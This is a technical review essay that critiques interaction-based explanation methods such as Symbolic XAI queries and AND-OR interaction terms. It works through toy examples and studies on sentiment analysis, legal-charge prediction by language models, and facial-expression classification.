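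Rerunning the same heatmap method after each deletion can by itself produce a large advantage. Suppose a classifier gives "great" 4 points and "superb" 3 but caps the two together at 5, and "funny" adds another 1.5. A text with all three words scores 6.5. Removing "great" lowers the score by 2, removing "funny" by 1.5 and removing "superb" by 1, so an occlusion heatmap ranks them in that order. Once "great" is gone, however, the cap no longer matters and "superb" contributes its full 3 points. Someone who follows the original ranking removes "funny" next and gets the score down to 3, while someone who reruns occlusion removes "superb" and gets it down to 1.5.

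The problem is worse if the queries were computed by masking, because the relevance of ¬S is then the same score that the curve records. The method would choose each word by masking every remaining word in turn and taking the one that gives the lowest score. It would be hard for a fixed ranking to beat this, though not impossible, because removing the word that lowers the score most now can lead to higher scores later. The method also takes more computation. For a sentence of twenty words, a single occlusion ranking takes twenty masked runs, and repeating it after each removal takes 210.

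Schnake and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, adding words to an empty text. The natural query for this version is S ∧ ¬rest, and the same objection applies.

They don't state whether they used masking or LRP walks for this experiment. LRP seems more likely, because they call their way of picking the next word a "local best guess", an expression they take from two papers on LRP, and a remark in their appendix also suggests LRP. If they used LRP, the result would be considerably more interesting, because the low areas would be evidence for the walks and wouldn't follow from the definition of the query.

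Even then, we wouldn't know how much of the improvement required formulas. The comparison omits an obvious baseline, an LRP heatmap recomputed after every removal. If it did as well as the queries, users could get the same benefit from a tool they already have, with some extra computing. The same goes for PredDiff, which, if rerun after each removal, would amount to the masked version of the query ¬S, as long as both methods remove words in the same way.

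### Sentences of the form "A but B"

In a sentence of the form "A but B", B usually decides the overall sentiment. For example, a reviewer who writes "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" probably liked the film. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016) wrote this pattern as a logical rule, that the sentiment of the whole sentence should agree with the sentiment of B, and trained a neural network to follow it.

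Schnake and colleagues tested whether their automatic search would find this rule in a classifier that nobody had taught the rule. The search returned a query that includes words of B in 83.9 percent of cases and one that excludes words of A in 93.5 percent. They give the number of sentences as 36, but no whole number of sentences out of 36 produces either percentage. Both percentages fit 31 sentences, with 26 and 29 successes. For a sample of that size, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 67 to 93 percent and about 79 to 98 percent, so the pattern is clear but its exact strength is uncertain.

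It is less clear that the pattern is the "but" rule. Two classifiers could both score clause A at −2 and clause B at +3. The first adds the scores of whichever clauses it sees and ignores the word "but". The second also adds the scores, unless "but" joins the clauses, in which case it counts only B.

| Parts present | Classifier that adds | Classifier with the "but" rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 |
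| B | +3 | +3 |
| A and B, without "but" | +1 | +1 |
| A but B | +1 | +3 |

In both classifiers, "but" scores 0 alone and changes nothing when only one clause is present. We can treat the two clauses and "but" as three features and run the search by hand, using ordinary correlation over all eight sets. The formula B ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬but wins for both classifiers. Its correlation with the interaction terms is 0.86 for the classifier that adds and 0.70 for the one with the rule. Both would count as successes in the tally, since the formula includes B and excludes A. A classifier without a rule for "but" can therefore pass the test, as long as A and B move the score in opposite directions and B has the larger effect.

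A better query can tell the two classifiers apart. The relevance of A ∧ but ∧ B is 0 for the first classifier and +2 for the second, and calculating it takes eight runs of the model. The user can also swap the clauses. "The acting is superb, but the plot is thin" contains the same words as before, so the score of a classifier that only adds would stay the same, while the score of one with the rule should turn negative.

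Schnake and colleagues don't show heatmaps of these sentences, so the comparison has to rely on the example. With one score for each part, occlusion gives the adding classifier −2 for A, 0 for "but" and +3 for B. For the classifier with the rule, the scores are 0, +2 and +5. Both heatmaps show that B drives the positive prediction, which is most of the information in the winning formula. The heatmaps also show a difference between the classifiers at "but", which the winning formulas leave out in this example because they are identical. A real heatmap would be messier, with one score per word.

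#### Is B enough by itself?

Schnake and colleagues then ran a larger test on 410 sentences, giving the classifier only clause B of each. Its accuracy was 84.39 percent, compared with 84.63 percent on the whole sentences, a difference of one correct answer (346 against 347).

This looks like strong support for the rule, but much of it may come from the choice of sentences, which were selected because their label agrees with the label of B. For such a sentence, a classifier that judges short phrases well will give the right answer from B alone, however it handles "A but B". As we saw, this classifier was probably trained on short phrases. The selection therefore makes high accuracy on B very likely, but it doesn't guarantee high accuracy on whole sentences, because A could still lead the classifier to the wrong answer.

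Accuracy is also an indirect measure here, because it compares the classifier with human labels. Explaining the classifier requires knowing how often it gives the same answer for B alone as for the full sentence. The classifier makes 63 mistakes on whole sentences and 64 on the B clauses. If these mistakes fall on nearly the same sentences, its answer almost always stays the same. If there is no overlap, its answer changes in 127 of the 410 cases, or 31 percent. Counting the changes directly would give the actual rate.

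The selection also affects the search for formulas. When the clauses have opposite sentiments and the classifier's prediction matches B, the interaction terms inside B will tend to favour the prediction and those inside A will tend to oppose it. A search for sets with high terms should then pick B and exclude A, for the same reason as in the adding classifier. Sentences where the prediction matches A despite the "but" would be a harder and more informative test.

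#### What researchers already knew about "but"

Researchers had evidence well before Symbolic XAI that neural networks learn this regularity without having it built in. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (2018) repeated the experiments with the built-in rule and found smaller benefits than originally reported, nearly all of them from one of the method's two mechanisms. Context-dependent word representations from a pretrained language model captured the "A but B" pattern more effectively, without any explicit rule. Crowdworkers also judged the sentences, and the models' errors were strongly related to how ambiguous the sentences were. Some of BERT's 63 mistakes may therefore be on sentences that people also disagree about.

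*SentiBERT* (2020) uses a stricter test. The two sides of "but" in each sentence have different sentiments, and an answer counts as correct only if the model gets the whole sentence and both halves right. Three variants of BERT did this for 26.1 to 29.4 percent of the sentences. Part of the gap between these figures and 84 percent comes from requiring three correct judgements at once. If each judgement were independently right 65 percent of the time, all three would be right only 27 percent of the time. This scoring does have an advantage over using B alone, because a model can't do well by getting only the dominant clause right.

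So the formulas didn't reveal the role of B. They could have shown how a particular model combines the clauses in a particular sentence, and the relevance of "A ∧ but ∧ B" would have been more useful for that than a count of which words the winning formula contains.

### Negation and contrast in newer models

Later work on language models that write text has looked at "but" more directly. *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (2023) tracks a model's sentiment predictions word by word through a sentence. After an opening such as "I'd love to chat", the predicted sentiment reverses abruptly at "but", before the model has seen any of B. In two other sentences, the prediction was nearly neutral before "but", then rose in one and fell in the other, depending on what came earlier. A separate check found that the model's predictions at "but" were accurate. The effect of "but" therefore depends on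 A, which the tally of winning formulas can't show. The study found this by reading predictions at successive words, without using formulas.

There are many more tests of negation, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews several. In 2023, Truong and colleagues tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks and found that the models were often insensitive to the presence of negation. Larger models did no better and sometimes did worse, and only training models to follow instructions reduced the problem. In the same year, García-Ferrero and colleagues built a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences and found that models relied on superficial cues. Further training on such sentences helped but didn't fully fix this.

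Those models are several generations behind today's, so we can infer little about current systems from their failures. More recently, Elkins and Chun (2026), described in the same review, tested how some open-source models respond to negation in ethical decisions. The models endorsed prohibited actions 77 percent of the time under simple negation and 100 percent under compound negation. A sentiment classifier's correct handling of "not good" is therefore weak evidence that a language model will handle "do not" in an instruction.

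Most of these researchers change the wording and watch the output. For example, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) takes items from existing benchmarks, negates them using fixed rules, and has people and language models check the results. Such a benchmark can show whether a model treats negation consistently across many texts, which a formula for a single prediction can't. The benchmark could find the sentences a model gets wrong, and queries could then show whether the negation affected the word it was supposed to reverse.

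*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was expressed with a prefix, as in "unlikely", or with the word "not", as in "not likely". A query over words can measure the separate contributions of "not" and "likely", but it can't do this for "unlikely", where the negation and the thing it negates are a single feature. The user would have to split the word into pieces first, and the model may never have processed those pieces separately.

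## Do language models reach legal judgments by reasoning that lawyers accept?

A language model could name the right criminal charge for reasons that no court would accept, and it takes legal training to say which facts support a charge. To look for such cases, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, split the scores of four language models into interaction terms and had people with legal training mark which facts ought to count. By this standard, over half of the interactions were unsound, even where the models named the right charge.

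The method comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It starts from the same interaction terms as Symbolic XAI and adds separate terms for "or".

### Terms for "and" and terms for "or"

A Harsanyi term counts only when every feature in its set is present. Zhang's group calls this an AND interaction. An OR interaction counts as soon as at least one feature in its set is present. The group's AND-OR logical model predicts the score of an input in which only the features in T are visible:

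h(T) = b + Σ I_and(S) over all sets S inside T + Σ I_or(S) over all sets S that overlap T

The constant b is the score of the fully masked input. OR terms can make an explanation shorter. For example, explaining the toy model that needs at least one of two features takes three AND terms (+1, +1 and −1) but only one OR term (+1).

To find the terms, the researchers divide each score into an AND part and an OR part. They start with equal halves and shift an adjustable amount γ between them:

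v_and(T) = ½ v(T) + γ(T)

v_or(T) = ½ v(T) − γ(T)

The Harsanyi formula turns the AND part into AND terms. For the OR terms, they apply the same formula to the OR part, but with visible and masked features swapped and the sign reversed:

I_or(S) = −Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v_or(all features except T)

Every choice of γ gives terms that fit the scores, so a program searches for the choice that minimizes the sum of the terms' absolute values. This penalty resembles LASSO, a statistical method that pushes many coefficients to zero. The researchers then drop any terms below a small threshold.

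The penalty doesn't always pick out one explanation. The made-up scores for "not good" were 0 for the empty text, −1 for "not", +3 for "good" and −2 for both words. Two different sets of terms reproduce all four:

| Term | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −4 |
| good | +3 | 0 |
| not AND good | −4 | −1 |
| not OR good | 0 | +3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | 8 |

No split has a sum below 8, so these two are equally good under the penalty. In the first, "good" is positive evidence and the pair reverses it. In the second, "good" has no term of its own, and "not" is strongly negative by itself. Such ties may be rarer with ten features than with two, but a user who sees only one list wouldn't know the other exists.

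### What the matching theorem proves

Chen and colleagues prove that the full logical model gives exactly the same score as the network on every masked version of the input. They call this the universal matching property and use it to support their claim that the explanations are faithful.

The proof adds up the AND terms of all subsets of a masked input T. The score of a smaller set L enters this sum once for every set between L and T, half the time with a plus sign and half with a minus, so it cancels. Only the AND part of the score for T remains. The same argument works for the OR part after swapping visible and masked features, and the two parts add up to v(T).

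Like the Harsanyi formula, the theorem holds for any table of scores, including random ones. The exact match is an algebraic identity, so it can't be evidence about how a model reasons. There are about twice as many terms as scores, which is why the researchers can choose γ.

The empirical claim is that a small number of terms is enough. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 50 to 150 salient interactions per prompt, out of roughly 2,000 candidates when there are ten features. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) reports averages between 10.2 and 79.1 for networks that process text, photographs and 3D shapes. With only the 100 largest terms, the logical model still accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in the networks' scores on masked inputs. So few terms would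 fit random scores much less well.

Sparsity is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues trace it to two conditions: on average, the score must rise as more features become visible, and it must rise smoothly. They note that their proof doesn't depend on any particular architecture and that other black-box systems could also meet the conditions. Even a classifier that does no reasoning and just adds up ten word scores needs only ten terms to explain.

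The researchers' choices also help keep the list short. Besides fitting γ, Chen and colleagues mask a phrase by replacing its internal representation with a fixed list of numbers trained to make the interactions as sparse as possible. The number of salient terms therefore depends partly on this fitting, which adds to the usual problems of masking.

### How the legal study worked

Chen and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's R1 series are general-purpose. SaulLM-7B was trained on English legal texts, and BAI-Law-13B on Chinese ones. The cases came from five datasets, two in English and three in Chinese, with 100 randomly selected cases per task. One of the English datasets covers the European Court of Human Rights.

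Two legal experts with over ten years of experience picked ten informative phrases in each case, and the rest of the text stayed visible as background. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases into three types by majority vote. *Relevant* phrases are the direct reason for the judgment. *Irrelevant* phrases give circumstances, such as the time of day. *Forbidden* phrases are misleading, typically because they describe what somebody else did. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2025), reports that the group's legal experience ranged from two to twelve years and that three members had been criminal trial judges for over eight years.

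These labels determine how much of each interaction counts as "reliable". An AND term is reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase. An OR term is reliable in proportion to the share of relevant phrases in its set. The main measure is

reliable ratio = total strength of reliable effects / total strength of all salient effects

where strength means absolute value. Chen and colleagues conclude that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect justifications, and that the models specialised in law also fell short. Since the ratio weighs terms by strength, "over half" refers to a share of the total strength and not to a number of interactions.

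Tied explanations can give different ratios. Suppose that "good" were a relevant phrase and "not" a forbidden one. The first split of "not good" would then be 38 percent reliable (3 out of 8) and the second 19 percent (1.5 out of 8), although the model's scores are identical. An auditor could rerun the search for γ from different starting points and report how much the ratio changes.

#### What ratio should we expect by chance?

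Whether a ratio of 40 percent is poor depends on what it is compared with. The rules make some cases much easier than others, because a single forbidden phrase disqualifies an AND term, while an irrelevant phrase is allowed alongside a relevant one. For the three cases where the earlier version lists every vote, the table gives the share of all possible single phrases and of all possible AND pairs that the rules would count as reliable.

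| Case | Relevant / irrelevant / forbidden phrases | Single phrases | AND pairs | Reported ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fist fight | 4 / 6 / 0 | 40% | 67% | 76.9% and 77.0% |
| Assault with two attackers | 4 / 2 / 4 | 40% | 31% | 41.5% and 44.5% |
| Robbery of a judge | 3 / 7 / 0 | 30% | 53% | 81.4% |

In the fist fight, the distracting phrases were mostly about emotions, such as "anger". In both the fist fight and the robbery, the models gave clearly more weight to relevant phrases than expected by chance. In the case with two attackers, they did hardly better than a model that spreads its weight evenly over single phrases. This comparison supports Chen and colleagues' claim that the models had trouble with facts about the wrong person, but not a general claim that the models ignore the facts that matter.

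The cases also differed from typical legal files. In those they analysed in detail, the researchers cut the descriptions to the essentials and added emotional words or occupations as distractions. They explained the model's judgments only when these were correct. A test like this is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't measure how often they affect ordinary cases.

### One victim, two attackers

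In the assault case, Andy and Bob deceive Charlie, and the three have an argument. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing slight injuries. Bob hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. SaulLM gives "Assault" as Andy's crime and BAI-Law gives "Intentional Injury". Both answers are correct, each under a different legal system.

Chen and colleagues single out six terms behind SaulLM's answer:

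| Term | Effect on "Assault" | Whose act or its result | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| slightly injured | +0.47 | Andy's | reliable |
| bit | +0.33 | Andy's | reliable |
| bit OR slightly injured | +0.10 | Andy's | reliable |
| with a shovel | +0.93 | Bob's | unreliable |
| injuring | +0.19 | Bob's | unreliable |
| death | −1.04 | Bob's | unreliable |

The effects are in log odds. If the model writes the charge as a single token, +0.93 multiplies the odds of "Assault" by about 2.5, and −1.04 divides them by about 2.8. Over all of each model's salient terms, the reliable ratio was 41.5 percent for SaulLM and 44.5 percent for BAI-Law. "Death" also counted against BAI-Law's answer, with an effect of −0.43. Chen and colleagues infer that the models memorise which weapons go with which verdicts and don't work out who did what.

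The ratio may overstate how much of the reasoning is unreliable, because it uses absolute values and so counts two large effects even when they offset each other and barely change the score. Bob's three terms add up to only +0.08, while Andy's add up to +0.90. But Bob's terms may offset each other only by luck. If Bob had used the shovel without killing anyone, the text would have contained the shovel but not the death, and the score for Andy might have been too high.

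The negative term for "death" may make legal sense, because "assault" competes with graver charges such as murder. When somebody has died, a lesser charge becomes less likely unless the text makes clear that someone else was responsible. Reclassifying this one term as reliable would raise the reliable share of the six terms in the table from 29 to 63 percent.

Even a perfect reader's scores would produce interaction terms like these. For example, a case might contain the phrases "Charlie died" and "from Bob's blow", and the reader has to identify Andy's crime. If the reader sees only the first phrase, they will consider murder and lower the score for assault, say by 1 point. When they also see the second phrase, they attribute the death to Bob and restore the score. The interaction terms are −1 for "Charlie died" and +1 for the two phrases together. These terms cancel, so Bob's blow doesn't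 affect the final judgment of Andy, but the ratio still counts them as 2 points of unreliable strength.

The real case is less favourable to the model than this example. The names stayed visible as background, so a careful reader could have linked the death to Bob from the grammar alone. The effect of "with a shovel" is also hard to defend as legal reasoning, but a single-phrase term describes what the phrase contributes when the other nine are hidden. The shovel may then be the only clear sign of violence in a text that also mentions deception, which would make "assault" a better guess than "fraud".

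A more direct test would change one thing in the full text. Removing "with a shovel" takes one extra run and shows how much the phrase affects the judgment on the full case. Swapping the names, so that Bob bites and Andy kills, would show whether the model keeps track of who did what. If it still answered "Assault" for Andy, that would be far stronger evidence than a large interaction term.

### The labels judge phrases, not arguments

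A defence lawyer might argue that Andy only bit Charlie, that the bite caused slight injuries, and that Bob struck the fatal blow. This is a good argument for charging Andy with assault rather than murder. It also depends on "death" and "with a shovel", so any AND term that captured it would count as unreliable.

The rules are also too lenient. They don't check whether a phrase counts for or against a judgment, so a model that treated biting as evidence *against* assault would get credit for using a relevant phrase. They also accept "bit" combined with "morning", because an AND term needs only one relevant phrase.

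Whether a fact about Bob matters to Andy's case is itself a legal question. Andy and Bob deceived Charlie together, and many legal systems hold participants in a joint attack responsible for some of each other's acts. The experts mostly agreed that a judgment about Andy should not rely on Bob's acts. Fifteen of the 16 marked "death" as forbidden, but three marked "hit" as relevant. Chen and colleagues asked for simple, uncontroversial cases to keep such disagreements rare, which makes the labels more reliable but excludes much of what lawyers argue about.

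### A judge, a volunteer and a programmer

In the robbery case, two men with a knife rob Andy as he walks home from work at night. The model has to name the men's crime, and Andy's job is irrelevant to the answer. SaulLM answered "Robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer.

Changing one word and reading the answer is enough to understand this striking failure, without any interaction terms. The terms add some detail about where the change comes from. "A judge" by itself contributed +0.19 to "Robbery". The combination of the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" contributed +0.22 for the judge and +0.06 for the volunteer.

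The reliable ratio rose from 81.4 percent for the judge to 84.0 percent for the volunteer, even though the answer became wrong. A user who monitored only this ratio would conclude that the model had improved. The combination that shrank from +0.22 to +0.06 counts as reliable because it contains the relevant phrase "belongings" and the experts had marked the occupation as irrelevant rather than forbidden.

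Chen and colleagues describe the result as occupation bias, which may be right, but one case with five occupations isn't enough to distinguish bias from a general sensitivity to wording. If "Robbery" and "Not mentioned" had nearly equal scores, many neutral rewordings could change the answer. To show bias, a researcher would have to compare occupations across many cases and check how often neutral rewordings also change the answer. In another case, changing an occupation from "lawyer" to "programmer" switched the answer from "Larceny" to "Theft". Those two charges overlap so much that the switch could reflect a different choice of word rather than a different judgment.

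### Cancelling terms and short patterns

Chen and colleagues also conclude that roughly 60 percent or more of the interaction effects cancelled each other out, which they read as a sign of ambiguity in the models' judgments. The earlier version of the study lists the figures for 15 combinations of model and dataset. Fourteen lie between 63 and 98 percent, and the other, for SaulLM on the human rights cases, is 30 percent.

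Clear logical rules can produce cancellation too. Suppose a charge requires at least two of three conditions. Writing this rule with AND terms gives each pair of conditions +1 and the set of all three −2, which keeps the total at 1 when all three hold. Four of the 5 points of strength then cancel. A high cancellation figure could therefore come from noise, from a clear rule like this one or from conflicting evidence.

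Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models rely mostly on interactions among small numbers of phrases. They compare this with a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and say the finding challenges the assumption that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning.

The tests gave the models no chance to show reasoning that lawyers would accept. For the Chinese criminal cases, the prompt asked for the charge "in one word" and ended with the start of the answer, so the model had to name the charge immediately. In all the tests, the score measures how likely the model is to produce the judgment itself. One of the four models, DeepSeek's, was designed to write out long reasoning before answering, a step the tests skipped. A preference for short patterns in these tests is therefore evidence about the models' first guesses.

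It also isn't clear that short patterns are a flaw. They count against a model in the legal study, but Zhang's group treats them as trustworthy in other work. Zhang, Ren and Lou checked which interactions also appeared in a second network that they had trained on the test data. Over 70 percent of the effects of single features reappeared, compared with about 33 percent for sets of six. Short patterns were therefore more stable, though a stable pattern can still be too simple for a lawyer.

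### Do different models use the same interactions?

Lou and colleagues gave pairs of open models the same financial texts and encyclopedia articles as prompts and compared the resulting interactions. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. For each predicted word, only 2 to 22 interactions were shared, while 58 to 78 were not. The shared interactions were simpler, stronger and less prone to cancel. They accounted for 61 to 77 percent of the score among the more advanced models tested, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B. Older models such as BERT shared less.

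This makes it less likely that the large terms are accidents of one network. But the researchers always explained a word that both models ranked highly, which makes agreement more likely. Models can also agree on a mistake, for example because they were trained on similar texts. In the assault case, "death" had a negative effect in both SaulLM and BAI-Law, even though one model was given the case in English and the other in Chinese. Lou and colleagues would count this agreement towards reliability, but Chen and colleagues' experts had marked the phrase as forbidden.

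Specialised training may not add much. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions while training existing language models further on labelled examples. At first, the training mainly removed complex interactions that cancelled each other out. After this brief phase (the first 1,000 training steps in one example), the models mostly learned new interactions of the same noisy kind and rarely learned reliable ones. That would fit the finding that models specialised in law also fell short, although "reliable" here does not refer to lawyers' approval.

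### How stable are the interactions?

A small edit to the prompt can alter the interactions even when the answer stays the same. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions and made trivial changes to the template around each question, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". They counted an interaction as unstable if its sign flipped or its size more than doubled or fell by more than half.

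For a question about which animal does *not* lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which comes closest to the logic of the question, fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When the model's answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent were unstable.

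Part of this instability, which Qin and colleagues take as a hidden weakness of the models, could come from the way it is measured. The two splits of "not good" show that the terms can differ even when all the scores are identical, so a slight change in the scores might lead the search to a different split. Terms for large sets combine many scores and magnify small errors, and Qin and colleagues did find that interactions among many words were the least stable. Comparing the scores on the masked inputs before any split would show how much of the instability comes from the model.

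Either explanation is a problem for the legal study. If changing capital letters can reverse interactions, the +0.93 for "with a shovel" may not hold for another wording of the question. Anyone who reports such a number as a fact about a model should average it over several wordings. Qin and colleagues found less sensitivity to such changes in larger models, in models further trained on instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples. They also found less in dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, than in models that activate only some of them.

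### When the model can reason before it answers

In a newer study, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They gave it the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the court had found a violation. Three senior law students compared its assessments of 22 cases with the court's own.

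The court examines such cases in four steps: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was proportionate. The students rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly the model dealt with each step.

| Prompt | Steps present | Thoroughness | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Steps written by a legal expert | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
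| Steps the model derived from the court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

Even with basic instructions, GPT-5.4 nearly always followed the structure that the court uses. This is very different from guessing a charge from the word "shovel", and it is a good reason not to apply Chen and colleagues' conclusions about 7-to-14-billion-parameter models to current systems. Raina and colleagues nevertheless call the analyses structurally complete but "substantively shallow", which is harsher than the students' ratings suggest.

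The predictions are weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. Always answering "violation" would have been right 77 percent of the time, and the difference between 77 and 82 percent is one case out of 22. The prompt that produced the most thorough reasoning didn't produce better predictions. Some of the judgments also appeared before the model's training cutoff, so they may have been in its training data.

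Chen and colleagues measured which phrases change a model's answer, which is evidence about its behaviour but a crude guide to its arguments. Raina and colleagues had people judge the arguments but didn't test whether they determined the answer. GPT-5.4 also used 1,700 to 3,550 tokens of internal reasoning per case on average, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. A well-structured assessment could accurately describe how the model reached its decision, or it could be a justification written afterwards.

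Interaction terms would be difficult to compute for a model that reasons at length. Lou and colleagues explain only a single predicted word and say that their results may not apply to multi-step reasoning. A case with ten phrases needs 1,024 masked versions, and the model would write a different chain of reasoning for each, possibly with a different result every time it ran. Changing a few legally relevant facts is more practical. Removing the fact that made an interference disproportionate should change both the model's argument and its prediction, if the argument reflects how the model reached that prediction.

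## What did formulas reveal about a classifier of facial expressions?

People read a facial expression partly from how the features combine, so a smile under wide, frightened eyes doesn't look happy. Schnake and colleagues used their queries to check whether an image classifier also combines the eyes and the mouth, and found that it mostly didn't in the photos they examined.

The classifier was ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, which a developer had trained further on the FER2013 dataset. Pierre Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville created FER2013 for a contest that *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013) describes. The photos came from Google image searches for 184 emotion-related keywords, according to *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016). They are greyscale, measure 48 by 48 pixels, and fall into seven classes: angry, disgust, fear, happy, sad, surprise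 and neutral.

Schnake and colleagues divided each image into three regions. They used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in images, to mark the eyes and the mouth. The third region, called "rest", contained everything else: the cheeks, nose, forehead and chin, as well as the hair and the background.

### Happy mouths and sad eyes

In the introductory example, an LRP heatmap gave the mouth high relevance and the eyes much less. Heatmaps for two further photos, one happy and one sad, highlighted both regions, but the queries separated their contributions. The query eyes ∧ mouth had little relevance in either photo, while mouth ∧ ¬eyes was more relevant in the happy photo and eyes ∧ ¬mouth was more relevant in the sad one.

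Schnake and colleagues find this strategy reasonable, because a smile is a strong sign of happiness while a sad person's mouth can look neutral. But a turned-down mouth is also a familiar sign of sadness, so the opposite result would have sounded reasonable too. Their reasoning is therefore not evidence that the model uses this strategy.

The queries add less to the heatmap here than they did for "not bad". With the occlusion weights used in this experiment, the relevance of the mouth splits into two parts:

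A(mouth) = A(mouth ∧ ¬eyes) + A(mouth ∧ eyes)

If the second part is close to zero, the first part is nearly the same as the mouth's ordinary occlusion score. So the formulas mainly show that one score per region would have been enough for the eyes and the mouth, which the heatmap alone couldn't confirm.

The result also leads to a testable prediction. If the eyes and the mouth don't interact, hiding both should lower the classifier's performance by about the sum of the drops from hiding each alone. The result doesn't extend to smaller parts, because the queries cover the mouth only as a whole. The classifier might still combine the two corners of the mouth in a complicated way.

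### Comparing the two classes across many photos

Two photos are too few to establish the classifier's strategy, so Schnake and colleagues repeated the analysis on many happy and sad photos. For each photo and query, they computed the query's relevance for the "happy" score and subtracted its relevance for the "sad" score. A positive difference means the query favours "happy" over "sad".

The differences for mouth ∧ ¬eyes were higher in happy photos. The pattern for eyes ∧ ¬mouth and sadness was similar but slightly less clear. When a region supported one of the two classes, it usually counted against the other or supported it less.

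Some separation between happy and sad photos was bound to appear. Together with ¬eyes ∧ ¬mouth, the three queries already discussed cover every interaction term exactly once, so the four queries' differences add up to the full gap between the "happy" and "sad" scores. A classifier that usually gets these photos right has a positive gap for happy photos and a negative one for sad photos, so at least one of the four queries must be higher, on average, for happy photos than for sad ones. The experiment can show which queries separate the photos most, and for that we would also want to see the results for ¬eyes ∧ ¬mouth.

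Happy and sad are also easy to tell apart. Fear and surprise are harder. *Facial Emotion Recognition on FER-2013 using an EfficientNetB2-Based Approach* (2026) lists them among the most common confusions, since both often involve widened eyes and an open mouth. If the eyes and mouth matter jointly for any pair, it may be for one like this, where neither region alone is enough to tell the two expressions apart.

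### Most of the photo is "rest"

Schnake and colleagues list all the interaction terms for one face. The two largest are for "rest" alone and for "mouth" together with "rest". They conclude that "rest" is crucial for this prediction, but their later discussion of happy and sad faces covers only the eyes and the mouth.

The formula mouth ∧ ¬eyes allows two sets, the mouth by itself and the mouth with everything else in the photo except the eyes, though it is easy to misread as "the mouth alone". The table uses made-up terms with the same two at the top, for a photo that scores 6 for "happy".

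| Regions in the set | Interaction term | Query that the set passes |
|---|---|---|
| rest | 2.5 | ¬eyes ∧ ¬mouth |
| mouth, rest | 2.4 | mouth ∧ ¬eyes |
| mouth | 0.3 | mouth ∧ ¬eyes |
| eyes, rest | 0.4 | eyes ∧ ¬mouth |
| eyes | 0.2 | eyes ∧ ¬mouth |
| eyes, mouth | 0.1 | eyes ∧ mouth |
| eyes, mouth, rest | 0.1 | eyes ∧ mouth |

The relevance of mouth ∧ ¬eyes is 2.7, compared with 0.6 for eyes ∧ ¬mouth and 0.2 for eyes ∧ mouth. The mouth without its surroundings contributes only 0.3, though, and the classifier gives the photo 2.5 of its 6 points when the eyes and the mouth are both missing. A user who saw only the three relevance values would miss this and conclude that the classifier relies on a smile.

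A heatmap can hide this because "rest" covers so much of the image. ViT-Base usually cuts an image into 196 patches. Suppose the mouth covers 12 patches with a relevance of 0.2 each, and "rest" covers 170 patches with 0.015 each. The mouth looks bright and "rest" looks blank, but the total relevance is 2.4 for the mouth and 2.55 for "rest". Adding up heatmap scores by region would reveal this without any formula.

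A large term for "rest" doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier relies on the wrong things, since cheeks rise in a smile and foreheads crease in distress. The patches in "rest" might also add the same amount to both scores for any face, such as 2.5 points for "happy" and 2.5 for "sad", in which case they wouldn't affect the choice between the two. Subtracting "sad" from "happy" relevance for "rest" as well would show whether they affect it.

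One concern is that the classifier uses the hair or the background. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a review, describes a comparison of three expression classifiers in which a standard vision transformer gave importance to the edges of the image for some classes. The comparison relied on attention weights, a doubtful kind of explanation, and it concerned a different model. Still, it is a reason to divide "rest" into face and background and check which of them the classifier uses.

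#### Where to draw the borders

Dividing "rest" further would leave the published query scores unchanged. With occlusion weights, the relevance of mouth ∧ ¬eyes depends only on which patches count as mouth and which as eyes:

A(mouth ∧ ¬eyes) = v(all except eyes) − v(all except eyes and mouth)

Moving the border of the mouth region, however, can change a formula's relevance even when the photo and the classifier stay the same. For example, a classifier might add a total of 3 points for "happy" if it detects upturned lips, the creases beside them, or both. If the mouth region includes only the lips, removing it doesn't change the score, because the creases remain, and mouth ∧ ¬eyes gets a relevance of 0. If the region also includes the creases, the relevance is 3.

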